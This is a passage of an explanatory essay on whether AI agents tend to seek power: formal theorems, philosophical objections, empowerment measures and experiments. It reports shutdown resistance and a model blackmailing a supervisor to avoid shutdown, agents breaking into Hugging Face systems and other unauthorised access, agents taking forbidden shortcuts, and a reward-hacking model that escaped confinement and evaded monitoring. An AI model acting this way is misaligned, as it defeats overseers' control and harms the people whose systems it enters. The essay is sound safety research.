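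Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, reach the same fraction by swapping rewards. In their example, the video game character Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and four of them put the 10 on the right. Swapping death's reward with the cherry's or the apple's turns each assignment that makes death best into two different assignments that make survival best.

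The result depends on how patient the agent is and on how someone divides the world into states. An agent with a discount factor near zero considers only the next state, so it is equally likely to go left or right. If the two right-hand endings differ only in their wallpaper, and no goal the agent might have depends on wallpaper, they count as one ending and the chance of going right falls to one half.

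### POWER

The value of the right branch before anyone knows the goal is what Turner and colleagues call POWER. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the most reward an agent with reward function $R$ could expect to collect from state $s$, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be a probability distribution over reward functions. Then

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

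Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a POWER of ½, because a random reward averages ½. At the second fork, it can take the better of two rewards, which averages ⅔. With $N$ end states one step away, its POWER is $N/(N+1)$.

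### What Turner and colleagues prove

The general theorems replace the fork with a comparison between sets of futures. One state has at least as many options as another if the futures available from it include a copy of those available from the other, once someone has relabelled the states. There are three main results:

1. A state with more options in this sense has at least as much POWER for most distributions of rewards, whatever the discount factor.
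2. If two actions lead into separate regions, and the first region contains a copy of the second, then the first action is at least as likely to be optimal for most such distributions. This also holds for every discount factor.
3. An agent that cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future will, for most reward functions, end up somewhere other than any one particular state where it could stay for good. A switched-off machine can't go anywhere else, so such an agent usually avoids shutdown.

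"Most" here means that, for any reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards among the states favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that the larger set cannot lose. The two sets can tie, but they also give conditions under which the smaller set can't always match the larger one.

The third result is easy to overstate. For a robot idling in the middle of a room, where it could stay for good, the result implies only that most goals would not keep it on that exact spot. Shutdown differs from idling because the robot cannot leave it for a better state.

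It is also not always best to seek POWER. In a counterexample from Turner and colleagues, a crossroads leads to three end states, and a side street leads more directly to two of them. With evenly spread rewards, the crossroads has a POWER of ¾ and the side street only ⅔. But for two-thirds of goals, the best end state is one of the two that the side street reaches, so the side street is the better route.

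The proofs assume a finite world that the agent can observe completely, an optimal policy, and an environment with the right symmetry. Turner and colleagues state that they have not proved that superintelligent AIs will seek power. They conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They write that they don't yet understand formally if, when or why POWER-seeking agents would disempower others.

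### Agents that are not optimal

Real machines rarely find the best possible policy, so Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition they call retargetability. A decision procedure takes some setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. It is retargetable from death to survival if swapping parts of the setting would turn any choice of death into a choice of survival. If $n$ different swaps do this, and no two ever produce the same new setting, then at least $n$ settings favour survival for every one that favours death. A procedure that chooses death whatever its settings is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

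Turner and Tadepalli apply this to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple and collects treasure. DQN, an early deep-learning method, explored too poorly to learn how to leave the first room, so rewarding it for treasure elsewhere could not get it to leave. Go-Explore, another method, explores much better, and different rewards could probably direct it to many collections of treasure, most of which lie outside the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will usually be easier to redirect with rewards, and so will tend to produce agents that seek power.

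The same counting can also favour moves that kill the player. If four of the game's five opening moves are fatal, a procedure whose settings attach to moves rather than final outcomes will tend to pick a fatal one. Turner and Tadepalli draw this distinction, and consider agents of this kind less worrying but also less useful. Their definition also covers a procedure that picks its final outcome at random. This procedure usually leaves the first room because most possible outcomes are outside it, so its leaving is not evidence about its goals.

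### Goals that come from training

Designers reward behaviour they like rather than picking an agent's goal at random, and the agent may learn any goal that fits those rewards. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level during training. Seeking the coin and seeking the end of the level earned the same reward, so the agent could have learned either goal. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

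Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks one of the fitting goals at random. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. If a goal favours shutdown, we can make it favour carrying on by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. This works because, in their model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other reward repeatedly. If $n$ states allow such a swap, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the fitting goals favour carrying on. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

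More states qualify as the agent becomes more patient. For example, a state ten steps away, where the agent could then stay, qualifies only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.82.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training, so the rewards that shaped its goal have no bearing on its choice. The second is that no reward is negative, so continuing to operate never lowers the agent's total reward. An agent with negative rewards for every state except shutdown would shut down. Krakovna and Kramar list both assumptions as simplifications and call for research on how likely they are to hold.

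Turner's view of the theorems has changed. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner concluded that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, since most possible goals conflict with ours. But in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, also from 2022, Turner argued that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that aim at reward. Reward changes the agent during training, but the agent may end up pursuing something else. If so, a theorem about the best policy for a reward function may not describe an agent trained with that function. Turner has since said that the theorems are still informative about goals that an agent represents internally and uses in planning.

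### Whether power predicts a choice

Philosophers have asked how much of this holds without the assumptions of reinforcement learning. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. If Sia faces a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, however much money or safety one of them brings. If there are three acts, she has at least a 25% chance of picking each one.

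Gallow does find that Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, and give her more choices later. The first bias arises because the value of an act with many possible results is an average over many random desires, so it is usually middling. An act with one certain result is more often very good or very bad, and the very bad ones don't matter because Sia picks the best act available. This bias could count against survival, since a disruptive new agent may make the future less predictable by staying alive. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second bias, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

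The third bias fits the fork, where the branch with a further choice wins two times out of three. But Gallow denies that having more choices later is the same as having power in any ordinary sense. Power can also be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people, but few try to become billionaires, because of the time and the risk of failure. Likewise, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by gathering resources first. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that these arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

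Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim. Tarsney's agent faces a tree of choices and chance events, and its power at any point is the range of probability distributions over final outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers everything another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it than the other. If the better position extends that range in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will almost certainly choose it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a living agent could do nothing and get whatever outcome its death would have brought.

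Gallow objects that under some definitions of power, the claim that power is useful is true but uninteresting. Tarsney replies that the results also imply that an agent that gains from extra power may accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the agent can care about. Gallow's agent, Sia, can have desires about how an outcome came about, so being dead and being alive but idle are different results for her, and she might prefer either. Tarsney's argument about survival treats them as the same result, so it works well for an agent that wants paperclips but less well for one that dislikes waiting.

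### When power does not rank the options

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each.

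| The agent's goal | Value of ruling one out | Value of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Nobody can say which position agents will tend to choose without knowing which kind of goal is more common. Real choices often involve trade-offs like this, so knowing that an agent wants power would often not be enough to predict what it does.

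The difficulty disappears if the agent can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position could serve its goal better, whatever the goal is. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, and an agent with little influence might take large risks to get it. Tarsney therefore expects power to better predict the behaviour of a superhuman AI with a good chance of taking over than that of an AI with many strong rivals, for which seeking power has serious downsides and never brings anything close to full control.

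Someone can have even absolute power in this sense without taking anything from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, but each would give way if anyone suggested something else, so each of them could get any pizza they chose. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer to one another.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

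The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems don't show that agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control, which a prediction of catastrophe requires. The theorems are mostly about agents that avoid shutdown. Resistance to shutdown would help to explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that an AI would try. An agent whose goal is to save the whales could want to stay on and be well placed to achieve its goal so that it can save them.

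Gathering resources might connect the two, but Turner and colleagues only conjecture that part. Thorstad also cites Gallow's point that disempowering people could close off options, since it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, discussing how strongly an AI would want power, point out that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the people who live in them.

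Thorstad's second objection is to how the theorems count options. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it might count a different sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so the theorem implies that most goals favour going in. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make agents safe. But a sensible agent might see little difference between the sheep, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the same doubt applies to the count that made shutdown look unattractive.

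The doubt seems justified. The two endings that differed only in their wallpaper raised the same problem on a smaller scale. Counting states is informative only if we have reason to think the agent's goal distinguishes between them.

The third objection is that an agent's choices don't depend on how its values could be reassigned. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. Most reassignments of these values would make it avoid shutdown, but with its actual values it chooses shutdown. The theorems matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with the other values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her. Someone could swap those values on paper and add blackmail and murder to the list of alternatives, but this wouldn't show that Thorstad could easily have become a criminal.

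Turner and colleagues accept part of this. They note that some reassignments may be much more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, but doesn't claim that the goals of real AIs will be close to random.

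Thorstad's objection is strong against treating the share of goals that favour seeking power as the probability that an AI will seek it. Estimating that probability requires evidence about which goals training produces. Krakovna and Kramar come closest to linking that share to trained AIs, but only by assuming that training doesn't affect the rewards that matter in the new situation.

### How POWER differs from empowerment

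POWER measures how well an agent could do across many goals, while empowerment measures how many outcomes it could select, regardless of goals. The difference is clear if an agent sets some lamps just once and each combination of settings has its own random reward between 0 and 1.

| Situation | Possible outcomes | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 1 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| One lamp | 2 | 0.667 | 1 bit |
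| Two lamps | 4 | 0.8 | 2 bits |
| Ten lamps | 1,024 | 0.999 | 10 bits |

A switched-off agent has no empowerment but still has a POWER of 0.5, because a random goal may happen to be satisfied with the lamps off. The tenth lamp adds a full bit to empowerment but almost nothing to POWER.

This affects how much risk an agent would take. The earlier agent risked shutdown to go from 1,024 outcomes to 1,048,576. If it maximised expected bits of empowerment, it would need a chance of success above one half, whatever goals were considered. If it maximised POWER, the chance it needed would depend on which goals were averaged over. With evenly spread rewards, it would need a chance above 99.8%, because it already had nearly all the POWER it could get. If each outcome had only a one-in-a-million chance of being worth anything, about 0.16% would be enough.

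Turner and colleagues prefer their measure for two further reasons. Empowerment requires a fixed horizon, and the score may never converge as the horizon grows. An agent that must step from a hallway into one of three rooms, and then back, has three possible positions after an odd number of steps and one after an even number, so its empowerment alternates between 1.58 bits and zero. Empowerment over final states also ignores what happens on the way. Two places that offer the same number of final states get the same score, even if only one lets the agent choose which states it passes through first. The place that offers this choice has more POWER, because a goal may depend on those earlier states. Turner and colleagues accept that counting whole paths might fix this.

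POWER has its own weakness, because it assumes that the agent will find the best policy for any goal. By that measure, a person has the power to win the lottery, since one of the tickets on sale will win. Turner and colleagues propose a version that counts only the policies an agent would come up with, which is similar to Cannell's remedy for the problem of a fortune hidden behind a cryptocurrency key.

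### Why the theorems do not transfer

The theorems concern a set of possible goals, whereas an option-maximiser has one known goal. Its designer could write that goal as a reward function that gives each state its empowerment score. The theorems would then show that most ways of reassigning those scores among the states favour avoiding shutdown. That result isn't needed here, because the original scores already give shutdown zero, the lowest possible value.

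Thorstad's objection about reassigned goals therefore fails against an option-maximiser, because its avoidance of shutdown doesn't depend on which goal it was given. The Dreamland objection is stronger. If an option-maximiser counted each sheep as a separate outcome, and Dreamland had more states than it could reach outside, it would enter Dreamland and stay there. It would then be harmless, unless it had first secured Dreamland's electricity supply.

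An agent with an ordinary goal takes the side street whenever that leads to its best outcome. An option-maximiser would always choose the crossroads instead, because more routes lead from it, and would stay there if it could.

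## What experiments and deployed systems show

In principle, watching a machine for long enough could show whether it seeks options for their own sake or only as a means to another goal. But researchers have built systems that maximise their future options only in small simulated worlds. Developers train language models, the most capable systems, on other objectives, so the evidence about them comes from tests and accidents.

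In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found no public examples of an AI system seeking power because its goals differed from people's. Several researchers Hadshar interviewed said their concern rested mostly on conceptual arguments.

### Agents that rebuild their world

The block world in which an agent bridged a lava stream also shows how option-seeking can reshape a place. Salge and colleagues used tiny worlds of 72 to 168 locations. The agent could take one of twelve actions at each turn, such as walking, picking up a block or putting one down. That allows about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 steps, so the agent tried 1,000 random sequences in an exact model of its world and counted the different locations they led to.

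Salge and colleagues gave this goal to agents with three different bodies. The flying agent, for which blocks were only obstacles, dug down through the middle of the world and destroyed what it dug out. The climbing agent could step up one block at a time, so it dug a pit and built staircases from the blocks. The closest parallel to the agent at the edge of the cliff was the agent that could neither fly nor climb, which usually stayed on the surface. It counted the places below among its options, but if it had dug its way down, it could never have got back up.

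Salge and colleagues also calculated how much empowerment each body would have had in a world that another had rebuilt. The flyer and the climber each made a world that suited its own body better than the other's. In one run the climber's world happened to suit the flyer for a while, but that advantage disappeared as the climber kept building.

An option-maximiser could therefore disempower others without competing with them for anything, by rebuilding a shared place to suit itself. A machine's needs differ from people's at least as much as a flyer's differ from a climber's. But the comparison was hypothetical, because each world had only one agent. A second agent could have objected or built things itself. A second climber would have benefited from the first one's staircases. Some changes might help almost anybody, such as the dam and trench that one agent used to stop a spreading lava flow.

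Later agents have learned to seek empowerment in richer settings, including the survival game Crafter, but this kind of training has hardly been applied to language models. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) describes earlier work as limited to worlds without language, except for the coding-assistant study, which applied the idea to short stretches of text and served the programmer. It leaves training a language-model agent on its own empowerment over states of the world to future research. The argument for danger is about highly capable option-maximisers among people, and these experiments included neither such agents nor people.

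### Measuring empowerment in language models

Song and colleagues measured the empowerment of existing agents instead. They hoped to judge how capable an agent is without having to write a separate test for every task. They estimate *effective* empowerment, which depends on what the agent actually does:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\big[I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t)\big].$$

Here $s_t$ is the present state, $a_t$ is the agent's action and $s_*$ is the state a random number of steps later. Their program, EELMA, works from the text record of many runs:

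1. It picks out what the agent observed, what it did next and what it observed some steps later.
2. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for different descriptions of the same situation.
3. The program learns to pick the true later observation out of a set of random ones. It does this once from the earlier observation alone, and once from the earlier observation and the action together.
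4. The average difference between the two scores is the estimate. It is large if knowing the action makes the future much easier to recognise.

Song and colleagues checked this on a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the right answers directly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the right answers was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means the two orderings are identical. The program also worked well when they reworded the observations, but simple counting did not, because it treated each new phrase as a new situation.

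Song and colleagues then tested four models on WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents. The models included GPT-4o and o3, which were no longer current by 2026. On three of the four sites, models with higher estimated empowerment tended to do better at their tasks, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The shopping site showed no such relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on finding the right page. When they pooled the WebArena results, the correlation fell to 0.39, which was still higher than the correlations for simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was.

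Some of the failures resemble the earlier example of the agent with a mirror, which scores highly without controlling anything that matters. In a customer-service test, small models invented invalid commands, and the variety of error messages raised their scores. On the copy of the forum Reddit, a model called Qwen2.5 left the test site in 43 of 106 runs, most often for the real Reddit. Its estimated empowerment was high although it did badly at its tasks. Song and colleagues think the model often confused the copy with the original, so leaving was not necessarily an attempt to escape.

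The result most relevant to control comes from a test in which Song and colleagues switched off automatic login on a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative value is an estimation error.) The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, probably because a correct username gives no access without the password.

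A monitor based on this method might detect when an agent gains access to something important, even if nobody had listed that kind of access in advance, but it couldn't show why the agent sought it. In Song and colleagues' web tasks, GPT-4o needed to log in to do its assigned work, and the prompt they print names the page that lists the passwords. They note that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power.

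### Shutdown and blackmail

Tests of shutdown resistance bear more directly on motive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a prominent test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message warning that asking for the next problem would run a script to switch it off. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three of the most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

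An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Thorstad objects that this was one study of one task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. A follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind is stronger evidence against the idea that the models wanted to survive. When they told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable system.

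An option-maximiser would have resisted permanent deletion harder than an unexplained interruption, because deletion removes more futures, but the models resisted it less. Their behaviour fits an agent that had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and wasn't sure which mattered more.

In a second well-known test, which is harder to explain as confusion, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to switch it off at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company believes this behaviour came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. On that account, the model was imitating a familiar story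 about machines rather than working out how to keep its options open, though such imitation can do the same damage as a real drive to survive.

Anthropic also says it has removed the behaviour from newer models, but good scores on such tests have become hard to interpret. Anthropic, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, decided not to report full results for its model Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's output had often included claims that it was being tested, so the company didn't trust its behaviour to be representative.

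### When a shortcut is no use

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to make their tests look like ordinary office work. Each of seven tasks had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or disabling the controls that would shut a machine down. They ran ten models three times on each task under each of eight conditions. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

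Models differed a great deal. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. The conditions mattered too:

| Condition | Runs in which a model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden | 4 of 210 |
| Forbidden, with critical stakes | 4 of 210 |
| Rules vague | 14 of 210 |
| Allowed and useful | 17 of 210 |
| Allowed but useless for the task | 1 of 210 |
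| Forbidden, with the official route blocked | 37 of 210 |

Models took the shortcut most often when they could not finish the task without it. They almost never took it when they were free to but it didn't help with the task. An agent that sought credits or access for their own sake should have taken the shortcut then too, at least where it would have gained more of either.

The records of individual runs support the same conclusion. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues judged that the model took the shortcut to complete its task in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of these it had tried the official route first. In one blocked task, the model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team to keep a service running. GPT-5.5 instead reported that it was 500 credits short and left the task unfinished.

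The tasks were short and set in simulated workplaces, and a model that suspected it was being tested might not have said so. The results are good evidence that the models tested did much of this because it helped with the task, but weaker evidence about what a model would do over months, when spare resources could be useful for many things.

Training can increase or reduce such behaviour. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave a small language model, OLMo-3, the same 76 prompts at successive stages of its training. At each stage they counted the answers that contained reasoning about things such as how to evade shutdown, copy itself or deceive people.

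The share of answers scored as power-seeking was 25% after the model had learned from example answers, and 38% after further training on which of two answers people prefer. The last stage rewarded correct answers to problems that a program could check. The share rose to 46% early in this stage, then fell to 12% by the end. This counts against the view that more reinforcement learning always produces more power-seeking. But the prompts tested what the model wrote, not what it did, and the two AI judges that scored the answers agreed on only 55% of them at the 46% peak. Alparslan and colleagues also stress that a positive score doesn't show that a model has a corresponding goal.

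### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity tasks. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint report with staff of the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, though OpenAI meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack.

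The agents gathered passwords, access and helpers, as an option-maximiser would, but they seem to have done so mainly to find out how an automated scorer would grade them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. They could already produce the answers by other means, but believed that the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting those answers.

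Two details are hard to reconcile with a wish for options. One agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. When its helpers found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although an option-maximiser would still have valued the access. Other agents risked ruining their own runs to gather information for the group, and some did crash or end their runs. An agent that maximised its own options would take that risk only if it expected to gain more options than it lost.

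The agents' interest in the score therefore explains the incident better than a final goal of having options, and their persistence at an impossible task explains how it began. The investigators also found that agents tended to help their "peers", which neither explanation fully covers. The investigators inferred the agents' motives from what the agents wrote while reasoning, and had to use other AI agents to read most of the records. They didn't study how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

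Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 acted without authorisation on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The company's preliminary view is that the models were reckless in pursuing the narrow goal of solving the exercise. They may also have explained away signs that the systems were real. The evaluators contributed by mistakenly telling Claude in some cases that it had no internet access.

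The models were again persisting at a task, and there was no sign that they sought access beyond what the exercise seemed to need. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had similarly written that it didn't believe Claude Mythos Preview had "dangerous coherent goals". The company has an interest in that conclusion, and it was still investigating the incidents when it published its account of them.

Anthropic's most informative evidence comes from training a model on 80 real training environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations it broke out of its confinement, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring so that it could cheat. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, behaved far less extremely.

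This is better evidence about causes than any of the incidents, because the researchers could compare the model before and after the extra training. It indicates that a machine can learn to take control of its surroundings without anyone rewarding it for having options. The main weakness is that another language model simulated the outside world's responses to the agent.

Anthropic has also described models that acted against a user's instructions from a motive of their own, such as protecting another model, rather than to complete a task or raise a score. This isn't option-seeking either, unless the protected model would be useful later.

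The reason an agent breaks into a system affects what would prevent it from doing so again. Tasks that can be completed and scoring that can't be cheated would remove much of the motive for an agent that wants a passing score, but they wouldn't stop an agent that wants access for its own sake.

### How to tell a goal from a means

An agent that gathers access during a task may want the access, the finished task or a high score. To separate these motives, experimenters would have to create situations in which they lead to different behaviour:

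| Situation | Wants options | Wants to finish the task | Wants a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is over, the score is final, and extra access is on offer | Takes it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| The last step of the task is to give up all access for good | Keeps the access | Gives it up | Gives it up if the step affects the score |
| The agent has full marks before it starts, and nothing can change them | Gathers access | Gathers what the task needs | Does nothing |

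The clearest sign that an agent seeks options for their own sake would be that it failed its task to keep access it had no other use for, which a machine built only to fetch coffee would never do.

Real agents often expect more work later, which gives them an ordinary reason to keep things that are useless now. An experimenter could allow for this by varying how many tasks remain. Suppose a key saves an agent one hour on one task in ten. An agent that cares about its tasks would value the key at two hours of work when twenty tasks remain, and at nothing when none do. An option-maximiser would value the key even after the last task, provided it expected to keep running. If it expected to be switched off straight away, the key would add nothing to its options, and the experimenter couldn't tell the two agents apart.

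Two existing results come close to this test, and both suggest that current models treat options as a means. Models in *Instrumental Choices* almost never took a permitted shortcut when it didn't help with the task. The models in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's follow-up gave up every option they had once the instruction to shut down was clear. The models could still have had a weak preference for options that obedience outweighed. Neither experiment varied how much future work the models expected.

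Training records could help investigators tell whether a model's hoarding of access reflects a goal or a plan for the task at hand. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that investigators should check whether they can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. If a model had often earned rewards by keeping access it didn't need, a goal would be the more likely explanation for its later hoarding.

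A capable option-maximiser might also recognise that it was being tested. It would then have a reason to hand back one key if that persuaded people to trust it with many more. Experimenters would need to offer it something it valued more than their trust, or find evidence of its goal that didn't depend on how it chose to behave.
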